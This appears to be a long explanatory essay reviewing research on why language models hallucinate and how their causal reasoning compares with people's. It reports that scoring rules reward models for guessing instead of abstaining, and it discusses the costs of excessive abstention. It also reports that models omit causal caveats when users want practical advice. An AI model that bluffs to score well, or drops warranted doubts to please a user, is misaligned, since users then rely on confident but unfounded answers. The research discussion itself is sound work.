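Correct birthdays are hard to sort from incorrect ones because they follow no pattern a model could use to work out one it hasn't seen. Statisticians estimate the share of unseen cases from the share seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, Kalai's team expects a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but then it would imitate its training text badly.

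Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai's team argues that it often doesn't because of how models are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten widely used tests the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to produce models that guess.

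The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that one of the possible answers is correct. If a model detects that the question about the dog's dose has no definite answer, guessing scores no higher than abstaining. The scoring rule therefore explains bluffing about a birthday much better than it explains invented facts in a maths problem, which are more likely to come from training on problems that always have an answer.

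The claim that scoring on public tests affects how models behave also needs evidence, because developers could reward abstention during training even if public tests don't. Tülu abstained less after the last stage of its training, which fits the argument because that stage rewarded correct answers. But this doesn't show that public rankings caused developers to train other models the same way.

### Would a penalty for errors help?

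Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and it loses t/(1 − t) points for an error. This is the earlier threshold rule solved for the penalty, so a target of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2).

In an invented example, three models take the same 100-question test. The first answers every question and gets 61 right. The second answers 60 and gets 51 right. The third abstains on every question.

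| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Answers everything | Answers 60 | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 61 | 51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 22 | 42 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −290 | −30 | 0 |

The selective model scores highest at the two middle targets. At 0.9 it scores below the model that never answers, because only 85% of its answers are right. It would have to become more selective as the target rises, so the instructions need to state the target. Kalai's team calls the ability to adjust in this way "behavioral calibration" and leaves open whether current models have it.

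Kumaran's team used thresholds similar to these targets, although the instructions didn't include a points penalty. All four models in the analysis abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was much too cautious. Koriat and Goldsmith's students also abstained more when the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. The two experiments used different questions and incentives, so they don't show whether the models or the students follow a target better.

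### What does too much caution cost?

Sun's team added a short instruction for the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, but its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. On the difficult web searches, that share rose by 28 percentage points and accuracy fell by 6. The team found the same trade-off in most of their comparisons, but didn't test whether the instruction's effects were statistically significant.

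The instruction may also have led agents to add the same warning to every answer. Sun's measure would look just as good in that case, because it counts admissions only in wrong answers. A warning helps the user only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

Unnecessary abstention also matters more in everyday use than in a test with many unanswerable questions. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. In a test with 100 of each, it abstains 70 times, and 60 of those abstentions are appropriate (86%). If a user asks it 1,000 questions and only 50 are unanswerable, it abstains 125 times, 30 times appropriately (24%) and 95 times on questions it should have tried to answer.

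## Given the same causal structure, do people and models draw the same conclusions?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc also claim that language models have no causal model of the world and rely on correlations. Researchers can test this claim by describing a small causal system to people and models, then asking both what follows from it. The closest comparisons so far use a collider, a causal structure in which two independent causes share one effect.

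A smoke alarm might go off because someone has burnt the toast or because the alarm is faulty. A woman hears it and suspects a fault. Then she smells burnt toast, which would account for the noise, so a fault now seems less likely. This is explaining away, which means lowering belief in one cause of an observed effect after learning that another cause was present. If she had been out of earshot, the smell would not have changed how likely she thought a fault was, because burning toast doesn't make an alarm faulty.

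If an alarm is ringing, learning that someone burnt toast makes a fault less likely, because the toast already explains the alarm. This inference is called explaining away. Someone who relied on simple associations would conclude that burnt toast makes a fault more likely, because both go with a ringing alarm.

### How much should one cause explain away another?

The answer depends on how strong the causes are and how often the effect occurs without them. Researchers often describe this with an equation called the leaky noisy-OR. Let C₁ be 1 if the alarm is faulty and 0 if it isn't, let C₂ be 1 or 0 in the same way for burnt toast, and let E be 1 if the alarm sounds. Then

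Pr(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂.

Each strength, m₁ or m₂, is the probability that its cause, when present, sets off the alarm by itself. The leak b is the probability that something else does, such as steam from a shower. The alarm stays silent only if all of these fail to set it off, so the equation multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the result from 1.

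Suppose b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8. The alarm then sounds with a probability of 0.1 if neither cause is present, 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 if one is, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 if both are. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each cause is present half the time. If the alarm is sounding and there is no burnt toast, the probability of a fault is

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89.

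If there is burnt toast, it is

0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54.

The experiments on people and models ask eleven questions about a system of this kind. For the alarm, the answers would be:

| What the respondent knows | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No fault and no burnt toast | Is the alarm sounding? | 0.10 |
| Burnt toast but no fault | Is the alarm sounding? | 0.82 |
| A fault and burnt toast | Is the alarm sounding? | 0.96 |
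| No burnt toast | Is there a fault? | 0.50 |
| Burnt toast | Is there a fault? | 0.50 |
| The alarm is sounding, no burnt toast | Is there a fault? | 0.89 |
| The alarm is sounding | Is there a fault? | 0.66 |
| The alarm is sounding, burnt toast | Is there a fault? | 0.54 |
| The alarm is silent (asked with burnt toast, without it, and with no information about it) | Is there a fault? | 0.17 each time |

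Explaining away is usually measured as the difference between the probability of a fault when there is no burnt toast (0.89) and when there is (0.54), or about 0.35. About a third of this difference is explaining away in the strict sense, as learning about the burnt toast lowers the probability of a fault from 0.66 to 0.54. The rest comes from learning that there is no burnt toast, which raises the probability from 0.66 to 0.89.

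The right amount of explaining away varies with the assumptions. If b and both strengths were 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.54. If each cause always set off the alarm and nothing else did, they would be 1 and 0.5. Independence is a stricter test because the right answer doesn't depend on b, m₁ or m₂. As long as faults and burnt toast are unrelated, learning about one shouldn't change the respondent's estimate of the other when they don't know whether the alarm is sounding.

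### What did people conclude?

The human answers in all the collider studies described here come from one experiment. Rehder and Waldmann's *Failures of explaining away and screening off* (2017) compared people who read a description of a causal system with people who saw samples of data from it. The later studies of models use the answers of 48 New York University undergraduates who received only the description.

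Rehder and Waldmann had the students read about sociology, economics or the weather, subjects they were unlikely to know much about. In one version of the sociology story, high urbanization causes high socio-economic mobility because big cities offer many opportunities, and low interest in religion also causes high mobility. Some of the relationships were reversed for other students, who read that high urbanization causes *low* mobility. Any beliefs the students already had about cities should therefore have largely cancelled out.

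The students first learned the story and took a test on it. They then answered the eleven questions in random order, with a diagram of the causes on the screen. They gave each answer by moving a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50.

Participants correctly rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. When the effect has occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other less likely, which is called explaining away. Participants did this only weakly, with a difference of about 0.1, or 10 points on the slider. They also rated a cause as more likely when the other cause was present, even when they knew nothing about the effect. The two causes were stated to be independent, so this is a Markov violation, named after the rule that determines which variables in a causal network are independent. Rehder and Waldmann attribute both errors to an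 associative bias they call the rich-get-richer principle.

Other experiments have found the same weakness. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes explaining away as a real tendency in people, but a weaker one than the causal structure predicts.

### Four models in early 2025

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave the same stories and questions to four models. Each prompt contained the whole story and one question, and the model had to reply with a number.

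| | Correlation with people's answers | Explaining away | One cause treated as evidence for the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | Weak | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Strongest | Slightly, as evidence against it |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Stronger than people | Least of all |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | None; the effect was reversed | More than people |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | None; the effect was reversed | More than people |

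When the effect was present, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro treated the presence of one cause as evidence for the other, as a reasoner using simple associations would. But all four models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, so that result can't distinguish causal reasoning from association.

The team then fitted a causal network to each student's answers, and to each model's answers in each version of the stories. They used a logistic equation, like the one for the cue and the cause, because it described the data better than the noisy-OR. The answers of GPT-4o and Claude had correlations of 0.88 and 0.89 with the fitted networks, compared with 0.78 for people. These higher correlations don't necessarily mean that the two models were more coherent than people, because correlations tend to rise when answers cover a wider range, and GPT-4o used the whole scale while people's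 average ratings covered only 66 points. The typical error doesn't improve with a wider range in this way, and by that measure only Claude (10.3 points) did better than people (11.5), while GPT-4o did worse (12.0).

The fits also suggest that models used their own knowledge of the topics. The strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 in every model's fitted network, but by only 0.12 in the average person's, so people apparently treated the two causes as interchangeable.

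### Can limited thinking explain the human pattern?

Weak explaining away and Markov violations could both arise from the *mutation sampler*, a shortcut that Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder proposed in 2020. In this account, a person imagines a series of possible situations and answers from those instead of calculating probabilities. The series starts with a case in which everything is present or everything is absent, then moves to other situations, favouring those that the causal network makes likely.

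With enough steps, the imagined situations occur about as often as the network implies, and the person's answers are correct. With only a few steps, the starting points have too much influence. The two causes match in both starting points, so the person overestimates how often the causes occur together. Each cause then seems more likely when the other is present, which produces a Markov violation and weakens explaining away.

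Dettki's team fitted this sampling model and estimated 3.7 steps for people, 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 2.9 for Gemini Pro, 4.3 for Claude and 5.2 for GPT-4o. After a correction for its extra parameter, the sampler described people, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro better than the ordinary causal network did. The improvement was tiny for Claude, and there was none for GPT-4o.

The order makes sense, since the models with the fewest estimated steps made the most associative errors. But the number of steps was estimated from those same errors, so it can't confirm that the models were sampling. The two models might have just learned that related words go together. Varying how long people have to think would test the sampler more directly in humans. If the sampler is right, more time should reduce both departures.

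### Newer models and meaningless names

A December 2025 poster by Dettki, Lake and colleagues, *Are LLMs Biased Like Us?*, extended the comparison to about 30 models. Most followed the stated causal rules more strictly than people did, although a handful followed them less strictly. Larger and newer models tended to agree more with people than smaller and older ones did. The poster's statement that people show "little to no" explaining away describes the wider literature, while the value of about 0.1 is for the 48 students.

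The fuller account by Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, covers more than 20 models. It belongs to the same project and uses the same students, so it isn't an independent confirmation. It does add three changes to the prompts, in all eight combinations:

- The stories used either the original names or random strings, so that "high urbanization" might become "high u8jzPde0Ig".
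- The prompts were either clean or padded with irrelevant text, such as a definition of interest rates or filler in mock Latin.
- The models either gave a number straight away or wrote a chain of thought first.

Most models explained away much more strongly than people did. Most also treated the two causes as independent, and only a minority violated the Markov condition in the way people do. The behavior of GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro therefore poorly predicted that of later models.

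A chain of thought brought the less human-like models' answers closer to people's, up to a correlation of about 0.85. Even a correlation this high reveals little about the reasoning process, since it can coexist with clear differences in explaining away and independence. Most of the eleven questions have an obvious rough answer (an effect is likely when both causes are present, and a cause is unlikely when the effect is absent), so respondents can agree on the broad ranking while differing on the few questions that separate causal from associative reasoning.

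The team also checked whether a model's answers were consistent with one another. They fitted a noisy-OR network to the answers to ten of the eleven questions, used it to predict the remaining answer, and repeated this for each question. Several models were about as predictable as people or more so, particularly when they wrote a chain of thought. A respondent who treated each question as a separate word puzzle would be unlikely to give such consistent answers. Still, the fitted network describes only the answers, not how the model reached them.

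The random strings provide better evidence against the claim that models use only correlations. A model has never read that u8jzPde0Ig and epfJBd0Kh8 go together, so it can't answer from a remembered link between them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much the same pattern of answers in all eight conditions, with strong explaining away and almost no Markov violations. For this structure, at least one model applied the causal relationships it was given. The result doesn't show that a model can work out an unfamiliar structure for itself, because Gemini may have learned to reason about colliders from the many textbook problems on them, and the prompts explicitly used the word "causes" to describe each relationship.

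Other models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers changed a good deal between conditions when it had to reply immediately, but much less when it could write out its reasoning first. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though a chain of thought largely restored explaining away. Dettki's team notes that even then models violated independence less than people did. But no students saw the random names or the irrelevant text, and that text might have made their answers worse too.

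### Are people biased, or are models too literal?

Suppose someone says that burnt toast sets off the smoke alarm. Most listeners wouldn't conclude that it does so every time or that nothing else can. A listener who thought nothing else could would assume the alarm was faulty if it sounded when nobody had burnt any toast, and would overlook other causes, such as steam from a shower.

Dettki and colleagues measure how literally a respondent takes the stated causes by subtracting the leak b from the average of the two strengths. The smoke alarm with b = 0.1 and strengths of 0.8 scores 0.7. The highest possible score, 1, means that the causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1, and most models scored above people. Some models scored below people when they replied immediately, but matched or slightly exceeded them when they used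 a chain of thought.

In the earlier fits, the average values for people imply that the effect occurs about 23% of the time when neither cause is present, compared with about 1% for GPT-4o. Kamath and colleagues found a similar contrast in ratings of everyday conclusions, with models mostly avoiding the middle of the scale.

Both readings of the stories are defensible, because the prompts don't specify how often the causes occur, how reliably they work or whether to consider other causes. The team points out that this omission may have affected people and models differently and could partly explain the gap between them.

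A respondent who takes the causes completely literally, and thinks each is present half the time, must show an explaining-away difference of 0.5. The finding that models explain away strongly therefore overlaps with the finding that they follow the stated rules strictly, and shouldn't count as separate evidence of better causal reasoning. Likewise, people could explain away weakly because they allow for many unmentioned causes.

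That allowance seems to account for only part of the human result. The average values from the students' fitted networks imply an explaining-away difference of about 0.18, still larger than the 0.1 the students showed. This calculation is rough, because averages can hide large differences between students, but it suggests that people explained away less than their other answers would justify. The slider's starting point at 50 may also have contributed. If it had shrunk every difference by a third, a true difference of 0.35 would have appeared as 0.23.

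Neither the slider nor unmentioned causes that act only on the effect can explain the Markov violations. If a student believed that one cause was equally likely whether or not the other was present, the slider would pull both answers towards 50 by the same amount, leaving them equal.

People might, however, assume that the two causes tend to occur together. Suppose the woman with the smoke alarm thinks a fault is 60% likely when there is burnt toast and 40% likely when there isn't, perhaps because she imagines a badly kept kitchen. This is by definition a Markov violation, and it also reduces her explaining away from 0.35 to 0.21, so one assumption produces both the Markov violations and the weak explaining away seen in people.

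Whether this assumption is a mistake depends on what the respondent has been told. Dettki and colleagues say respondents are told that the causes are independent, but their example prompt says that both can "independently bring about" the effect. That most naturally means each cause can produce the effect without the other, which could be true even if the causes often occur together. Rehder and Waldmann reversed some of the relationships, so a particular belief about cities and religion can't easily explain the violations, but a general expectation that the parts of a system vary together could.

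A clearer experiment would tell both people and models that the causes are unrelated and how often the effect occurs without them. If people's answers then matched the models', the present gap would reflect different assumptions about what the story leaves out. If people still treated one cause as evidence for the other, the associative bias would be the better explanation.

### Do the results extend to other structures?

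Three variables can also form a chain, in which one causes a second, which causes a third, or a common-cause structure, in which one causes the other two. Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, in *Chain Versus Common Cause* (2024), tested whether the structure changes how strong a single link seems. One group read that high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. Another read that loan defaults cause both high interest rates and inflation, and a third read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. Everyone then rated how likely it was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation. In a causal network, the strength of this link doesn't depend on what else is attached to it.

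The 323 participants also read stories about aliens and the criminalization of sex work. They rated the link about 9 points higher in the chain than in the common-cause structure, and about 7 points higher than when it appeared alone. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that the middle step of a chain looks like a mechanism, which people tend to trust. Both differences were statistically significant, but their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, were only 0.71 and 0.86. Both are below 1, which slightly favours no difference.

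GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous received the same stories. Their average ratings were 68 for the chain, 65 for the common cause and 55 for the link alone. The team concludes that the models had a bias similar to people's, and that language alone can therefore transmit it. The models rated the chain highest, but only by about 3 points. They also rated the link about 10 points higher in a common-cause structure than alone, while people rated these two about the same.

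The resemblance also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model's tokens are picked. At a temperature of 0, where the most probable token is always picked, GPT-4 showed no preference for chains. The models came closest to people at temperatures above 1, but some of that resemblance may be noise. The team compared chains and common causes by the distance between two sets of answers, which can't be negative, so random differences between the sets would usually make it greater than zero.

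The collider studies report results only at a temperature of 0, so they describe each model's most probable answer and could miss a bias that appears only in less probable ones. The two kinds of study also ask for different judgments. Keshmirian's participants rated the strength of a link rather than inferring one event from another, so their ratings can't show whether models that respect independence in a collider would also do so in a chain.

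## Does causal inference survive when the usual correlations fail?

In the collider studies, the prompt explained what caused what. People usually have to work that out, often from records in which two things are correlated only because of a third. Someone who relies on such a correlation does well until somebody intervenes, then fails as the cue follower did when the tester reversed the cue.

### Three questions about one pill

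Suppose 200 people have the same illness, 100 mildly and 100 severely. A pharmacy sells an ineffective pill for it. Most of the mildly ill feel well enough to go out and buy the pill, while most of the severely ill stay in bed. With or without the pill, 90% of the mild cases and 30% of the severe ones recover within a week.

| | Took the pill | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 72 of 80 recovered | 18 of 20 recovered |
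| Severely ill | 6 of 20 recovered | 24 of 80 recovered |
| Everyone | 78 of 100 recovered | 42 of 100 recovered |

Overall, people who took the pill recovered much more often, but the pill made no difference among the mildly ill or among the severely ill. The overall correlation arises because severity is a common cause, affecting both who takes the pill and who recovers.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Each gives a different answer about recovering without the pill:

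- **Association.** How likely is someone who didn't take the pill to recover? The table gives 42%.
- **Intervention.** How many people would recover if the pharmacy stopped selling the pill? The answer is 60%.
- **Counterfactual.** Maria took the pill and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Yes, because the pill does nothing.

The first two answers differ because they average over different groups. Only 20% of the people who chose not to take the pill were mildly ill, so

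P(recovery | no pill) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

If the pharmacy stops selling the pill, everyone goes without it, and half of them are mildly ill. Pearl writes this as

P(recovery | do(no pill)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60,

where "do" means that someone has set the variable from outside. If a doctor gave everyone the pill, 60% would recover as well. The correlation therefore disappears under intervention.

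Even a perfect experiment may not answer the counterfactual question. Suppose a trial finds that 60% of patients recover with the pill and 60% without it. The pill may do nothing, but it may also cure some patients and prevent an equal number of others from recovering. In that case, Maria, who took the pill and recovered, might not have recovered without it.

Steven Sloman and David Lagnado showed in 2005 that people distinguish observing from intervening. In one of their problems, the movement of part A of a rocket causes part B to move. Most people said A would still be moving if something prevented B from moving, but far fewer said so when asked about observing that B wasn't moving. Someone who had learned only that the two parts move together would answer both questions the same way.

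### Seeing causes where there are none

People who can draw this distinction may still see causes that aren't there. Psychologists study this with the contingency judgment task. Participants typically see 20 to 100 patients one after another and learn whether each took a medicine and whether each recovered. They then rate the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The contingency is

ΔP = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine).

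In a null-contingency task, ΔP is zero. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give this example:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Here, 40 of the 100 people who took the pill recovered, as did 40 of the 100 who didn't, so ΔP = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0. The 40 who recovered after taking the pill may still give the impression that it works. Earlier research that the team cites found that people often infer a cause from such data, even when they know of no way the supposed cause could work.

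The team gave GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 1,000 lists of patients, all with a contingency of zero. Some lists concerned real drugs such as paracetamol, or alternative treatments such as acupuncture. Others used invented names, such as "Glimber" for a disorder called "Drizzlemorn", or just letters. The models had to reply with only a number.

| | Average rating | Share of ratings that were 0 |
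|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Ratings were no lower for invented medicines than for real ones, so the models weren't simply recalling which drugs work. Carro and colleagues conclude that models repeat causal language without understanding causality.

That conclusion goes beyond the data. Every list had a contingency of zero, so the study can't show whether ratings rise when a medicine works. A model that gave 75 to a useless medicine and 95 to an excellent one would overrate the useless one but still be sensitive to contingency. The question was also ambiguous. A respondent who took "effective" to mean the share of treated patients who recovered would answer 40 in the example above, without comparing the two groups.

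Zero isn't clearly the right answer either, because the prompts don't explain how doctors chose which patients to treat. If they treated the sickest, equal recovery rates would suggest that the medicine helped. The team describes the lists as insufficient evidence of a causal link. The best response would be to say that, but the scale didn't allow it.

Still, an average rating of 76 is hard to defend when half the lists concern medicines nobody has heard of. The models may simply have counted poorly, since they had to tally up to 100 patients without writing anything down. Giving them the finished table, or letting them calculate ΔP first, would show whether they lack the rule or fail to apply it. The study also had no human participants, and the team considers earlier human results too different in method for a fair comparison. The study therefore does not show whether models or people are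 more prone to the illusion.

### A machine with a hidden rule

Unlike the contingency task, some versions of the blicket detector task let the respondent experiment. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the detector in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes. It is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. One blicket is enough under an OR rule, while an AND rule requires all of them.

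In one version, the learner first watches a demonstration that the machine follows one of the two rules. The learner then sees three new objects, A, B and C. Neither A nor B lights up the machine alone, but A and C together do, with or without B. Nobody tries C alone. If the rule is OR, C is a blicket and A isn't. If the rule is AND, A and C are both blickets. The learner's answer about A therefore shows which rule they are assuming.

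Christopher Lucas and colleagues gave a test of this kind to adults and to 4- and 5-year-olds in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*. As Gopnik recounts in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the two groups did equally well when the demonstration showed an OR rule. After an AND demonstration, the children were much better than the adults at putting the right combination on the machine. Her group later found the same pattern in low-income families in Peru.

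In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave language models a written version of the test and compared the answers with human data from *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017). The models answered like adults rather than children.

Most buttons and switches work on their own, so it is reasonable to start by expecting an OR rule. It is a mistake to keep expecting one after seeing that this machine needs two objects.

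GX-Chen and colleagues also let models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 experiment by typing commands to put objects on the machine or take them off. The models reliably worked out OR rules but struggled with AND rules. This was true across model families, sizes and prompt styles, and the models did worse with more objects.

### Why is the AND rule harder to find?

Suppose a learner knows that two of four objects are blickets. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, OR and AND, which makes 12 possibilities. If the learner tests each object alone, an OR machine lights up for the two blickets, so the four tests identify both the rule and the pair. An AND machine stays dark all four times, which reveals the rule but leaves all six pairs possible.

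The learner could instead test all the objects except one, leaving out a different one each time. An AND machine then goes dark whenever the missing object is a blicket, so four tests again leave only one possibility. An OR machine stays lit all four times, which leaves six possible pairs of blickets. The AND rule is therefore harder only for learners who start by testing single objects.

A series of tests provides log₂(N/n) bits of information, where N is the number of possibilities before the tests and n is the number left afterwards. The four single-object tests provide log₂(12/1) ≈ 3.6 bits for an OR machine, but only log₂(12/6) = 1 bit for an AND machine.

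In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children who explored freely averaged about 12.4 actions under either rule. GPT-4o explored more under the AND rule, which GX-Chen and colleagues treat as part of its bias. But any learner that starts by testing single objects will need more tests to solve an AND machine, so the extra exploration may be a sensible response to a poor start.

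As a possible remedy, the team had the model list many explanations of how the machine might work, treated them all as equally likely, and told the model to choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. In a version with eight objects, the gap between AND and OR rules disappeared when the list was long enough. The model could apparently use evidence for an AND rule once that rule was on its list. But the researchers supplied the strategy, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found it alone.

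### What happens when adults can experiment too?

In the older studies, adults watched someone else test the objects. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let 102 adults test four objects in any combination for as long as they liked, and had six models do the same in text. They called the objects that activated the machine "nexioms" in case anyone already knew the term "blickets". At the end, respondents identified these objects and chose between the two rules. The table shows how often they got both right.

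| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 was more accurate than the average adult under both rules, though Samiei and colleagues write that some models "approach" human accuracy. When it solved an AND machine, it also used slightly fewer tests than adults who solved one (10.4 against 11.2 on average). The team emphasizes that models still lag behind the "top" human explorers. It chose those people because their answers were perfect, so no model could have beaten their accuracy. The size of GPT-5's lead is uncertain because its 24 runs per rule cover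 only six arrangements of objects, each repeated four times.

Another 102 adults each watched one explorer's tests. Under the AND rule, 45% of them named the right objects, compared with 69% of the explorers, although both groups saw the same evidence. Adults' trouble with AND rules therefore seems to come partly from watching tests rather than running them. The resemblance GX-Chen's team found between models and adults likewise applies to adults who could only watch.

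A final group of 102 participants proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's. Only 12% of those facing an AND rule named the right objects. Samiei's team concludes that people learn best when they see the outcomes of tests they chose. The result may also reflect participants' confusion at seeing outcomes that didn't come from their own tests.

Models have improved quickly at this task. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA did worse on causal reasoning than on any other kind of task, and had particular trouble with blicket tests. It suggests that this sort of learning may require exploring the real world, not just learning from language. GPT-5's results count against this for simple machines, although the model may have learned a good strategy from published descriptions of blicket experiments.

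Success with blickets doesn't show that a model can recognize a misleading correlation like the one in the pill example, because the learner decides what goes on the machine, so no common cause can affect both the choice of objects and the light. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalGame* that existing tests of AI systems as scientists don't explicitly include hidden common causes, and they designed games that do.

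### When memory gives the wrong answer

A well-read respondent can answer many causal questions from memory. To prevent this, researchers set questions in imaginary worlds where causes have different effects. For example, they might describe a planet where rain dries the soil, then ask what a farmer there should expect after a storm. The correct answer is dry soil, but a respondent relying on memory would probably say wet soil.

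Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used this approach in 2024 to test people and models on analogies instead of causes. If "abc" becomes "abd", then "ijk" should become "ijl". In a shuffled alphabet where m comes after k, the answer is "ijm". People remained accurate when the alphabet changed, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse.

Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to do the counting, it solved the problems. If they are right, GPT-4 had worked out the rule but miscounted when applying it. A low score in an altered world therefore doesn't show by itself that a model was relying on memory.

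Two sets of questions by Zhijing Jin and colleagues more directly separate inferring causal structure from applying it. In Corr2Cause, the model is told which variables correlate and must infer the structure to decide whether a given causal conclusion follows. Carro and colleagues report that the models in the original study performed close to chance. Further training on such questions raised the scores, but they fell again when Jin's team renamed the variables or reworded the questions. The models had apparently learned the wording of the questions rather than how to infer causes.

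CLadder (Jin et al., 2023) contains about 10,000 questions across Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. It provides the causal structure and all the necessary probabilities, so the model only has to apply them. Even the leading models of the time made systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026).

More recent evidence is mixed. In the collider study by Dettki and colleagues, random names hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, so renaming need not disrupt a newer model that already knows the causal structure. But *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models did much worse on causal questions newer than their training data. The models may have answered the older questions from memory, but newer questions can also be harder because a model lacks background knowledge about recent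 events.

### Does a request for advice suppress caution?

People asking for advice seldom ask whether a correlation is causal. Okumura tested whether models would raise the issue unprompted, using six business scenarios in which a correlation didn't justify a causal claim. In one, labour costs were 15% lower at firms that had adopted AI, but those firms may also have differed in size and industry. In another, firms using AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents in order to cut meetings.

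Each scenario had an academic and a practical prompt. In the academic one, the model had to examine the data logically "from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical one, it had to give advice on a management decision, in a form the user could present at a meeting. Four models answered every prompt ten times, giving 480 replies.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored each reply from 0 to 3. Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem, such as a common cause or reversed cause and effect. A vague remark that the figures were "for reference only" didn't qualify.

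In a second experiment, the models answered the practical prompts again and were then asked to reconsider their judgment from a causal perspective. The last two columns show the share of cautious replies before and after that request.

| | Academic | Practical | Second experiment, before | Second experiment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
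| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the cautious replies to practical prompts in the first experiment came from one scenario, in which the user asked how the company should judge whether to adopt AI. The models were cautious in 34 of 40 replies to it. The other five prompts more or less assumed a course of action, for example by asking how to explain it effectively, and only 1 of the 200 replies to them was cautious. Okumura noticed this difference only after seeing the results, and one scenario is too few to establish what caused it.

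Although the request to reconsider didn't mention a specific problem, most replies then identified one. The models therefore had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. Okumura's explanation is that training models to be helpful makes them leave out doubts when a user wants a recommendation.

The experiment doesn't isolate helpfulness, however. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both mention causal relationships, while the practical prompt doesn't. The models may have discussed causes only because the prompts mentioned them. A better test would include an academic prompt that doesn't mention causes and a practical one that does.

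None of the scenarios contained good causal evidence, such as a randomized trial. A model could therefore have scored perfectly by listing possible common causes whenever someone mentioned causation, even if it couldn't tell strong evidence from weak. The scoring also relied heavily on one of the models being tested. Okumura checked 50 of its scores, all for Opus 4.7's own practical replies, and agreed with 90% of them.

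The study had no human participants, and a consultant preparing a persuasive slide might well leave out the same doubts. The finding still matters for users, because those who don't know that a correlation can mislead are the least likely to ask about it.

### Do models only track correlations?

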